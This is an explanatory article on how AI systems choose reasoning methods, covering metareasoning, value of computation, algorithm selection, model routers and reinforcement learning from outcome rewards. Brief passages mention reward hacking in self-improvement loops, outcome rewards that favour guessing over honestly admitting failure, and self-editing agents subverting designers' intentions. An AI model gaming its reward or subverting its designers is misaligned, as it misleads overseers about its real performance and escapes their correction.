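# Can AI systems learn which technique to use when? Method choice, tool selection and self-improvement loops

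## What does it mean for an AI system to choose a technique?

Choosing a technique means deciding which method to use for a task and how long to use it before switching to another. A technique, or method, is any distinct way of approaching a problem, such as a reasoning strategy, a software tool, a written procedure or a recipe for training a model. AI researchers have studied these decisions for decades under the name metareasoning, and psychologists study them in people. The choice matters more now that AI systems work for hours or days on one task, with many methods available and a limited budget.

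An AI agent, meaning a language model inside a program that lets it act, might have written most of a long mathematical proof. The main argument looks sound, but the agent hasn't checked one lemma, an intermediate claim on which the rest depends. It could spend the next hour checking the lemma, start again with a different approach, run a numerical search for a counterexample, or submit the proof as it stands. Finding a counterexample would disprove the lemma, but failing to find one would leave it unproved. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same case, without the numerical search, and points out that a bad choice does more than waste computing time. After one misjudgment, the agent may keep building on an approach that has already failed or discard a correct answer.

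Writing out a proof of a lemma is object-level work on the problem itself, while deciding to spend the next hour on that lemma is a meta-level decision about how to work. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, add a ground level beneath both, where an agent acts on the world. Object-level reasoning chooses those actions, and the meta level decides what reasoning to do and how much of it. Submitting its work is about the only ground-level action a proof agent takes.

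*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) illustrates the difference between object-level and meta-level reasoning with a question about volleyball courts in "The City by the Bay". Reading that phrase as San Francisco is object-level reasoning, and so is counting the games that went to a tie-break. Deciding to identify the city first, then list the courts, then count, is meta-level reasoning. A meta-level decision can be a hunch or a calculation, so the distinction is not between intuition and careful thought. The two levels also need not be separate parts of a system, since one model often does both in the same stretch of text, writing "this looks hard, try small cases" and then trying small cases.

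Some systems follow a method without choosing it. A designer can write a program that always splits a question among several search agents, or always alternates a step of reasoning with a call to a tool. That designer has made the meta-level decision in advance, without seeing the problem, and the program works well on problems that happen to fit. A system chooses a technique, in the sense that matters for what follows, when the decision depends on the problem in front of it. (Whether any program can make that decision well in general is a separate theoretical question, known as algorithm selection.)

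### Four decisions

The choice breaks down into four decisions, and they draw on different information.

An agent knows least about a problem when it chooses its first method. It has the problem statement and what it has retained about similar problems, but no evidence yet of how any method will perform on this one.

Deciding when to switch techniques depends on evidence from the current attempt, so a system needs some way to monitor that attempt. In people, the main signal seems to be confidence. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (Richardson and Ball, 2024) describes confident people as likely to carry on, while those with low confidence may change strategy, ask for help or give up. But people can be confident in a wrong answer. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people say the ball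 costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. The wrong answer comes easily, and that ease raises their confidence. *Metareasoning* (Ball and Richardson, 2025) summarises an account in which people check their first answer only if it feels somewhat wrong. A model that drafts a fluent but false lemma may have the same difficulty if nothing in the draft marks it as doubtful.

Deciding how much effort to spend means choosing how deeply to apply a method. In current products, people and models share this decision. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes an effort setting that runs from "low" to "max". The developer picks the level, and the model then judges for each request whether to reason at length before answering. At "low" it skips this reasoning on simple tasks, and at "max" it always reasons, with no limit on depth.

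When to stop has been studied the longest of the four. Cox and Raja describe a planner that always has a current best plan and can improve it given more time. The planner should continue only while the expected benefit of more planning exceeds the loss from delay. The difference between the two is the value of computation. To work it out for the unchecked lemma with invented numbers, suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the lemma has a 70% chance of being true. Submitting now is worth 0.7. A reliable check lowers the score by 0.05, and if the lemma turns out false, a fresh attempt lowers it by another 0.05 and succeeds 40% of the time. Checking first is then worth 0.755, which is better than submitting now. The value of the check depends on what the agent could do after learning that the lemma is false. If the fresh attempt would succeed only 10% of the time, checking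 first is worth 0.665 and the agent does better to submit.

When an agent stops, it also has to choose what to submit. If it has written several drafts, it may submit a flawed revision of a proof that was already correct. For this reason, Dahal and colleagues treat finding a correct answer and recognising it as separate abilities.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a bare model has no memory between calls; it answers one prompt and stops. The harness is the program around the model that turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent.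 The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a set format to do something such as run a command. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, so this basic design has no separate step for deciding to stop.

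The harness also manages memory. The prompt grows with every tool call, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Longer-term memory usually sits in files. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes a file of standing instructions that people write from notes that the model writes for itself after corrections. The harness loads both at the start of a session. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) adds that a harness needs at least one control, such as a spending limit or an automatic test, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. "Harness" also has an older meaning, in the term "evaluation harness", which is a program that runs a system on a set of tasks and grades the results only after the work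 is done.

### Learning from the outcome

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a verifier (a test, program or judge) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right. In the usual version, which *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out formally, each token counts as an action, and the verifier returns 1 if the finished text contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward then equals the model's probability of success, and training raises that probability. Some versions use −1 for a wrong answer, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes, but the score still doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

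An outcome reward grades none of the four decisions directly. Suppose the proof agent wastes an hour on the wrong method, switches, and finishes correctly. The whole attempt gets a reward of 1, including the wasted hour, and the algorithm has to infer from many attempts which choices helped. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) models reasoning as a sequence of task selections, which is close to a sequence of choices of technique, and raises the concern that a model can keep earning reward while relying on wrong intermediate steps. The reward doesn't measure effort either. Within the length limit, a correct answer earns the same after a hundred tokens as after a hundred thousand. The reward also favors guessing over stopping, because a guess with one chance in ten of being right earns 0.1 on average, while an honest "I could not prove the lemma" earns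 nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess when uncertain and a remedy, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer and the reward depends on both.

### Where knowledge of "when" can sit

A good mathematician might make it a rule to search for a counterexample before trying to prove a doubtful lemma. An AI system could hold that rule in any of four places.

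The rule could be stored in the weights, as a tendency to run the search in situations like those in training. The model then doesn't need a prompt to do so, and the tendency may extend to cases nobody wrote down. But nobody can look up the rule or correct it on its own. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, call such knowledge flexible but opaque, and add that what a model learns through further training can break down when the tasks change.

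Knowledge of when to use a technique could be written down as one line in a prompt, or as part of a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) goes further and keeps an agent's whole control policy as readable text, including when to run checks, how to recover from failures and when to stop, with ordinary code for operations that must be exact. Leung and colleagues favour graphs of goals and prerequisites. In their Minecraft example, a diamond axe needs diamonds, and mining diamonds needs an iron pickaxe. People can read and edit all of this, but someone has to produce it, and in most designs the model still has to interpret and act on it.

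The rule could belong to a separate controller, a part of the system that makes the meta-level decisions while other model calls, the workers, do the object-level work. In *MetaCtrl* (2026), the controller is a trained model that picks from a fixed menu of actions between stretches of reasoning by a second model, whose weights stay fixed. The controller's reward depends on whether the answer is correct and how much computation the reasoning takes. Dahal and colleagues do no training. Their controller is a language model that follows instructions, keeps a short account of progress and decides what to assign next. A controller still has to hold its rules in weights or in text, but separating it from the workers lets designers train, inspect or replace it without changing them.

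Or the system could have an outer loop that rewrites any of the other three. This self-improvement loop proposes a change to the system, tests it and keeps it if the score goes up. The system can start without the rule about counterexamples, as long as it has a procedure for finding such rules by trial. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. A loop can update either one. Changes to the weights are slow and expensive but tend to last, while changes to the scaffold are quicker and easier to undo. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) rates an agent that edits its own procedures as much riskier than one that adds to its stored facts or experiences, since an edit can introduce bugs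 or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

### Who supplies the knowledge, and do the gains compound?

Researchers disagree about whether people will have to supply the knowledge of which method fits which problem, or whether automated loops will find it. One argument for relying on people is that they already have this knowledge. The agent in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* learns to break down tasks from worked examples, which its designers wrote by recording how people talk through such tasks and translating the recordings into a formal language. Another argument is that models are unreliable sources of instruction on tasks they do badly. Leung and colleagues say that asking a model to extract procedures from documents is circular, because a model that tends to get steps in the wrong order is producing the structure meant to correct that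 fault. They regard expert review as the strongest safeguard where the stakes are high.

However, much of what people know about when to use a method is tacit, so they can't write it down. An automated loop can try thousands of variants without anyone explaining why the good ones work. It still needs a way to tell which ones are good, and that seems to be the main difficulty. A program can check whether a formal proof is valid with no person involved, but no comparable program can judge whether a line of research was worth starting. Human help can also be easy to overlook. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated and tested its own rules of thumb, and looks like an early automated loop. But Ren and colleagues report Jürgen Schmidhuber's criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed the unproductive rules by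 hand.

The other dispute is whether loops bootstrap, meaning that the gains from one round make the next round's gains easier. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s about an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design more capable successors. A loop can raise a system's ability without anything like that happening. Suppose a loop discovers the rule about counterexamples and adds it to the proof agent's instructions. The agent now proves more theorems, but the improver, the part of the loop that proposes changes, is no better at proposing them. Bootstrapping requires the improver to get better too, for instance because searching for counterexamples also helps it reject its own bad ideas. The gain must also transfer to tasks other than the ones that produced it.

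The gain also has to be real. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward. A loop that relies on testing accepts a change when a score rises, but a score can rise through reward hacking, where the system does better on the measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

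## Can a program in principle work out which method suits which problem?

No program can pick the best method for every conceivable problem, but a program can often pick well when new problems resemble old ones. By 2007, programs that choose among methods were winning competitions in solving logical formulas. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975; journal version 1976) framed the question the way researchers still do.

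*ASlib* (2015), which presents a library of test data for selection programs, gives a compact modern definition of algorithm selection. It assumes a set of problem instances drawn from some distribution, so that some kinds turn up more often than others. It also assumes a set of algorithms and a performance measure m(i, a), which scores algorithm a on instance i. The task is to find a mapping s that assigns an algorithm s(i) to each instance i so that the average of m(i, s(i)) is as good as possible.

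Finding m(i, a) for a new instance would mean running every algorithm on it, so Rice based the mapping on features, which are measurable properties of an instance such as the length of a formula. Computing features also takes time, and the *ASlib* definition counts that time as part of the selector's total.

The 2012 survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* cites a 2003 proof by Guo that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. Practical selectors aim for a weaker goal that Rice had already described, which is to choose, from a fixed class of mappings from problems to algorithms, the one that loses the least performance.

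### What a selector can gain

Suppose that two types of problem are equally common, and that two methods solve them at these rates:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Method B | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Perfect selector | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Suppose a selector identifies a problem's type correctly with probability p, then uses the method that suits the type it chose. It solves 40% + 40% × p of type 1 and 30% + 40% × p of type 2, so it averages 35% + 40% × p. At p = 0.5 it scores 55%, the same as using A or B for everything, and below that it scores worse. At p = 0.8 it scores 67%. If identifying the type takes time that lowers the score by 4 points, the selector beats using a single method only above p = 0.6.

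The threshold rises when one method does well on both types of problem. If B improves to solve 75% of type 1 and still solves 70% of type 2, B alone scores 72.5%, while a perfect selector still scores 75%. The imperfect selector scores 52.5% + 22.5% × p, which beats B only if p is above about 0.89. A better selector would use B by default and switch to A only when it was at least 89% sure the problem was type 1. If its confidence was accurate, it would do no worse than B on average.

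### Selectors for logic solvers

The best-known selectors work on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers turn planning, scheduling and circuit-checking problems into SAT formulas and pass them to programs called solvers. A solver that is fast on one formula can be much slower than other solvers on another. The usual practice was to test every solver on a sample of formulas and then use only the one with the best average performance.

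*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that chooses a solver for each formula. Before use, the system runs every candidate solver on a training set and fits a statistical model for each one that predicts its running time from a formula's features. Given a new formula, it first runs two solvers briefly to solve easy cases. It then computes the formula's features and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If the features take too long to compute, it uses a default solver.

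SATzilla gets some of its features by briefly trying to solve the problem. It spends about a second on each of two local-search methods, which start from a guess and keep adjusting it, and another second on a systematic search, then uses what happens as evidence. On industrial formulas the features took much longer to compute, averaging 14.4 seconds and hitting a 60-second limit on 19% of formulas.

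SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. On a mixed set of formulas, it averaged 159 seconds of computing time, against 389 for the best single solver, and solved 20% more formulas within the time limit. On industrial formulas alone, it was 23% faster and solved 9% more. These times include the early runs and the computing of features, so the gains already account for the time spent choosing a solver.

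People supplied part of the knowledge. Xu and colleagues say that, in general, the choice of features can't be automated and has to reflect an expert's understanding of the field. In later versions they automated other steps, for instance by having the system test 288 combinations of early solvers and time limits. They also found that removing a solver could improve overall performance, because the system's predictions are imperfect and could lead it to choose that solver by mistake.

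Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, replaced SATzilla's method with a much simpler nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the training formulas most similar to the new one and uses the solver that did best on them. Nikolić reports that this was more efficient than SATzilla and easier to understand.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem seems to rule out a program working out which method suits which problem. The theorem concerns search methods that look for a good point by testing points one at a time. It averages each method's performance over every possible function from points to values, with equal weight on each function. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) restates the conclusion that no algorithm does better than random search on this average, as long as none tests the same point twice.

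If all possible problems are weighted equally, the values a method has seen carry no information about the points it hasn't tested. For every function whose next point is good, there is another that matches it so far but whose next point is bad. The same applies to a program that selects methods, so no feature of a problem would help it predict which method does better.

Real problems are not spread evenly over all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the no-free-lunch theorem to hold on a given set of functions. The functions must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's values among its points always gives a function that is also in the set. Temperature maps don't meet this condition, because neighbouring places have similar temperatures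 and shuffling the readings would produce something unlike any real map. A search method that uses this similarity will therefore beat random search on temperature maps. Igel and Toussaint add that sets closed under permutation are a negligible fraction of all sets, and that practical classes of problem are unlikely to be among them.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* drops the equal weights without favouring any particular class of problem. It gives more weight to functions with short descriptions, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others.

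Wolpert himself thinks the theorems still matter when problems are unevenly distributed. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares cross-validation, which picks the method that did best on data held back from training, with a perverse rule that picks the one that did worst. Without some assumption about how the problems relate to the candidate methods, the two rules do equally well. Wolpert says nobody has formalised the assumption that would justify cross-validation. A selector trained on past problems relies on an assumption of this kind, that methods which did well on similar problems will do well on the next one. SATzilla's designers addressed this by choosing the target distribution of formulas before they built anything.

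### The value of one more step

Rice's selector chooses once, before the work starts, but an agent with a draft answer has to decide whether to do more work before submitting. I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program could choose which moves to examine by how much each examination would improve its decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Their value of computation, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, also includes the benefit of the later steps that a step makes possible. It assumes that the agent continues optimally, and subtracts a penalty for the later steps as well as the current one. The agent should take the step with the highest value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to language models.

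Suppose that an agent's candidate answer is right with probability 0.6 and that a right answer scores 1. A check costs 0.05, catches 90% of errors and never rejects a right answer. A retry costs 0.10 and succeeds half the time. Submitting now is worth 0.6. If the agent checks first, there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability 0.6 the answer is right, passes the check and scores 1.
- With probability 0.36 the check catches an error, and the agent retries. The retry is worth 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.40.
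- With probability 0.04 the error slips through and the answer scores 0.

Checking first is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.694, so the value of the check is 0.094.

The agent can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. An answer that has passed the check is right with probability 0.6 / 0.64, or about 0.94. Another independent check of the same quality would find an error in only about 6% of cases, which makes it worth roughly 0.02, less than its cost of 0.05.

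Working out every possible continuation is rarely practical, so Russell and Wefald valued each step as if it were the last. That shortcut fails in this example. A check made as the last step subtracts 0.05 and gains nothing, because an agent that finds an error has no better answer to submit. Retrying without a check is worth 0.40, less than the 0.6 from submitting at once. An agent following the one-step rule would therefore submit at once and miss the 0.094 gain.

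Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) explain in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever the rule favours another computation, the optimal policy does too, so the rule never computes for too long. The rule has worked better in practice than the example suggests. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald concede that the assumption is untenable in general, but their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

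Hay and colleagues also show that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the example, perfect information could add at most 0.4 to the score and the smallest penalty for a step is 0.05, so the best policy averages no more than eight further steps. This limit applies only to the average. They construct a case in which the evidence can keep returning to a tie, and the optimal policy may then run for any length of time, though long runs are increasingly unlikely.

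### Deciding how to decide

The example assumed that the agent knew the success rates of its checks and retries. It would actually have to estimate them, and if it lost more than 0.094 in value by doing so, it would have done better to submit without considering a check. But the agent can't know whether the estimate is worth making unless it estimates that too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states this objection generally. Each time an agent adds a level of reasoning to save resources on the level below, the new level uses resources too, and so on without end. Philosophers of rational choice face the same problem, which Thorstad (2022) treats as one of two paradoxes about rational agents with limited minds.

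The extra levels can also be harder than the original problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm show that even dividing thinking time among several problems is NP-complete, so no known method solves large cases exactly in reasonable time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) finds that, for one broad class of planning problems, choosing how long to plan takes appreciably more work than planning, and calls the optimal version impractical.

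This is a strong argument only against perfect control of reasoning. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that an agent that reasons well may do better with no metareasoning than with perfect metareasoning, because it reaches the same answer with less computation, but that some metareasoning can beat both. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treated this as a problem of how to divide time between planning the work and doing it, since time spent on planning is no longer available for the work.

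One practical reply is to simply stop the regress and use a roughly right rule that takes little compute, such as the one-step rule. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) defends this general approach. It accepts that the highest level will be suboptimal, and leaves good and bad strategies to be compared in advance, when no decision is pending.

Doing the work in advance also spreads its cost. If the same success rates hold for a thousand similar answers, an agent could spend 5 units estimating them once, which comes to 0.005 per answer and leaves most of the 0.094. Learned policies use the same economy. *Learning to select computations* describes thinking as a sequence of moves in which each state is what the agent currently believes, each move is a computation, and one special move ends deliberation. A training process can then learn in advance which move to make in which state, so that choosing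 costs little when a real problem arrives. (Some recent controllers skip the training and prompt a language model for its estimates of what each step would be worth.)

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a different standard of optimality. They note that the meta-level problem is often harder than the object-level one, so an agent that optimised the thinking behind each separate decision could never finish in time. They define an agent as bounded optimal if its program does as well as any program could on that machine, in that environment. The designer optimises the program as a whole, including its habits for choosing what to think about. No further level is needed because the program's score already reflects the time those habits take. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that such a program must exist because a finite machine can run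 only finitely many programs, and one of them, or a small group of equals, does better than the rest.

That settles the regress by definition but gives no method for finding the program. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal agents only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility. The definition also depends on a class of environments, so Wolpert's point applies, and a program that is optimal for one mix of problems may be poor on another.

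### Model routers

A model router performs algorithm selection with language models as the algorithms. It sends each query to one of several models, so that easy queries can go to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The scope for this looks large. *LLM Router* (2026) tested a pool of frontier models and found that on 61.5% of questions, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong. Evaluations usually compare a router with the best single model, used for everything, and with an oracle, an imaginary selector that knows in hindsight which models answered correctly and always picks one of them if there is one.

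Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routers on 21 datasets. One of their experiments used 20 small models of similar size, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the average scores:

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79% |
| RouterDC, the weakest router | 61.33% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01% |
| Avengers, the strongest router | 71.94% |
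| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10% |
| Oracle | 91.64% |

RouterDC did worse than using no router. The good routers scored nearly as well as picking one model for each dataset. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that much of the routers' gain comes from telling apart broad kinds of question, such as mathematics and code. These routers rarely found the right specialist. Avengers was right on 24.6% of the questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer.

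A second experiment used 13 leading models at different prices, and GPT-5 was the best of them. The top routers scored up to 4% higher than GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers failed to match it, and OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% lower. OpenRouter chooses from its own, larger pool of models, so its result reflects the pool as well as the routing.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the best was 10 to 30 points below the oracle. As with SAT solvers, a nearest-neighbour rule was as good as almost anything else. Leading routers can disagree on up to 70% of queries, but each wins about as many of those as it loses. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and little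 about which model will succeed on a particular hard query. Giving eight routers about ten times more training data, a larger network for reading the query, and full retraining raised their accuracy by 1.24 points on average, which left them about 13 points short of the oracle.

Lucky guesses seem to explain little of the oracle's lead. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with majority results over ten attempts on one benchmark, about 93% of the gap remained. Small differences between routers are harder to interpret. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on the same 294 questions with identical settings, and 5.37% of the individual scores changed between runs, so it is hard to tell what a router's lead of a fraction of a point means.

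Lee's experiment is close to the two-type example above. The questions came in seven types, including coding, mathematics and tool calls, and each type came in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and at least one other model answered 29 of those it missed. A fixed table with one model for each task type recovers 21 of the 29. Choosing a model for each combination of type and language recovers 2 more, which leaves 6 for a more sophisticated router. The table Lee adopted gives up a few of these gains, answering 262 questions correctly for $3.33 a run, while the best single model costs $7.69. However, Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, and each task type came from a single dataset, so the table had the equivalent of p = 1. A router in ordinary use has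 to identify the type itself and will encounter types that nobody has listed.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested that harder case by removing a whole family of questions from the training data and then routing questions from that family. They scored each router by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 sizes of penalty. A nearest-neighbour router that compared questions by meaning scored 0.6615 on one benchmark, and always using the best single model scored 0.6618. On the other benchmark the figures were 0.7529 and 0.7575. The router's assumption failed because most of the nearest neighbours of a question from a new family came from a single other family with a similar topic or format, which was rarely the one that best predicted which model would win.

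Torti and colleagues improved the nearest-neighbour router by changing how it measures similarity between questions. They passed each question partway through a small language model and compared the model's internal states instead of the questions' meanings. The router then scored 0.7007 and 0.7731, ahead of the best single model on both benchmarks. The new measure more often matched questions that needed the same answer format, although Torti and colleagues say this doesn't fully explain the gain.

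All of these routers choose before any model has tried the problem, whereas SATzilla spends three seconds on attempts and uses the results. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers should look at part of an answer, or at a model's confidence after a first attempt. This would take extra time and money, so a router would need a way to judge when an attempt was worthwhile.

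## Do language models learn to pick a way of reasoning that fits the problem?

Language models can learn to match their way of reasoning to the type of problem, even when the only feedback in training is whether the final answer was right. This works best when the types are easy to tell apart and the model already has a suitable method for each. Models seem to be worse at judging how long to reason, and open models often continue long after reaching a right answer.

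A router chooses between models, but a single model also has many ways to solve a problem. It can work forward from what is given, work backward from the goal or search through cases. Choosing among these methods is algorithm selection within a single model.

### How a right-or-wrong reward can teach choice

In the earlier two-method example, method A solves 80% of type 1 problems and 30% of type 2, while method B solves 40% of type 1 and 70% of type 2. Suppose a model starts out using each method half the time on both types. Nobody labels the problems or tells the model which method to use.

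The training algorithm gives the model a type 1 problem and collects 16 attempts. On average, eight use A and eight use B. About 6.4 of the A attempts and 3.2 of the B attempts are right, so the average score is 0.6. A common kind of training makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below that average, so a right answer counts as +0.4 and a wrong one as −0.6. The A attempts add up to +1.6 and the B attempts to −1.6. The algorithm also reinforces the correct B attempts, but the wrong ones outweigh them, so the model becomes more likely to use A on this problem.

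On a type 2 problem the sums are reversed, with −1.6 for A and +1.6 for B. If the model can tell the types apart, it learns to use A on type 1 and B on type 2, and scores 75%. If it can't, both updates change the same tendency. With equal numbers of each type they cancel, and the model stays at 55%.

An uneven mix of training problems can make the model worse at the rarer type. If three-quarters of the problems are type 1 and the model can't tell the types apart, the updates favour A overall, and the model learns to use A for everything. Its average score on the training mix rises from 57.5% to 67.5%, but its score on type 2 falls from 50% to 30%.

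The training mix therefore has to include problems on which different methods work best, and these must differ in ways the model can recognise. The model must also use each method now and then. If it uses method A in only 2% of attempts, about 72% of groups of 16 attempts contain no attempt with A, so the algorithm can't compare A with the other methods in those groups. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) addresses this by prompting the model to try several patterns of reasoning on each problem. It keeps those prompts out of what the model learns, so that the model later picks a pattern without them.

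### A controlled test

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran an experiment much like the two-method example in *Select and Improve*. To control which methods the model knew, they used an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic with only 11 numbers, written in shuffled symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the steps and the result and has to find the starting number. The forward method follows the steps in order, and the backward method starts from the end and undoes them. Either method can solve either type, but the forward method solves an inversion problem by carrying an unknown x through every step and solving an equation at the end.

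Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. One version learned only from forward solutions, one only from backward solutions, and one from a random mixture of the two. They then trained each version on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only right answers.

| Worked solutions | Accuracy on short problems, before outcome rewards | Accuracy on longer problems, after outcome rewards |
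|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Random mixture | about 80% | at least 95% |

The mixed version started by picking a method at random, so it used the less suitable one about half the time. During the second stage it learned to use the forward method for evaluation problems and the backward method for inversion problems. Most of its gain came from this, and a smaller part came from making fewer mistakes after picking the right method. The forward-only version improved on evaluation problems but hardly at all on inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear in any version, so the model learned from the reward when to use the methods it already had.

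They also tried training mixes with 75% and 90% evaluation problems. The mixed version still reached near-perfect accuracy, and its share of forward solutions matched the share of evaluation problems. The uneven mix did no harm because the model could tell the types apart, which was easy in this test because every inversion problem mentions an unknown element and asks for x. A proof agent with a doubtful lemma has no such hint about whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

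### What mixed practice does for pupils

Mathematics pupils also have to learn which method fits a problem. Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, explain that a lesson on parabolas usually comes with a set of parabola problems, so pupils know which method to use before they read the question. They therefore don't practise choosing a method, although problems that look alike may need different ones. For example, if Jo ran ¼ km and Mo ran ½ km farther, the pupil should add to find Mo's distance, but if Mo ran ½ as far, the pupil should multiply.

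In interleaved practice, consecutive problems need different methods. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida, with 787 pupils, to mostly interleaved or mostly blocked practice. Both groups worked on the same problems in different orders over about four months, then did the same review assignment. On an unannounced test a month later, the interleaved group scored 61% and the blocked group 38%. The US agency that funded the trial, IES, reports an effect of 0.83 standard deviations in *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*.

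That is a large effect for a classroom trial, but better choice of method may not explain all of it. Mixing problem types also spreads practice on each type over a longer period, which helps people remember, and Rohrer and Hartwig think this spacing probably accounts for part of the benefit. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports preliminary results for 813 pupils who practised on a digital platform, in a larger trial across eight school districts. Mixed practice again did better, but by much less: 0.18 standard deviations, on the borderline of statistical significance.

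In blocked practice, pupils can tell which method to use from a problem's place in the book, a cue they don't have in an exam. A model's training set can similarly give away the method. If all the problems that suit one method come from a single source with its own layout, the model may learn to choose the method from the layout. The comparison is limited because pupils in these studies saw the correct solutions and corrected their work, while an outcome reward only gives a model a score.

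### Backtracking and changes of approach

Companies began to report this kind of behaviour when they trained models to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in 2025, became known for backtracking, which means returning to an earlier point in its reasoning and starting again from there.

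Those reports show that the models changed approach, but not that they did so at the right moments. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking became more common because it helped on the training problems, just as forward solutions became more common when most problems suited them. They also cite work in which rewards unrelated to correctness reinforced a model's existing habits. So a rise in backtracking is weak evidence that a model has learned when to backtrack.

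*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, uses before and after training on 48,000 mathematics problems. The original and trained models each answered 240 questions 16 times, and a language model sorted the answers by method, treating algebraic simplification and exhaustive search, for instance, as different. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 answers.

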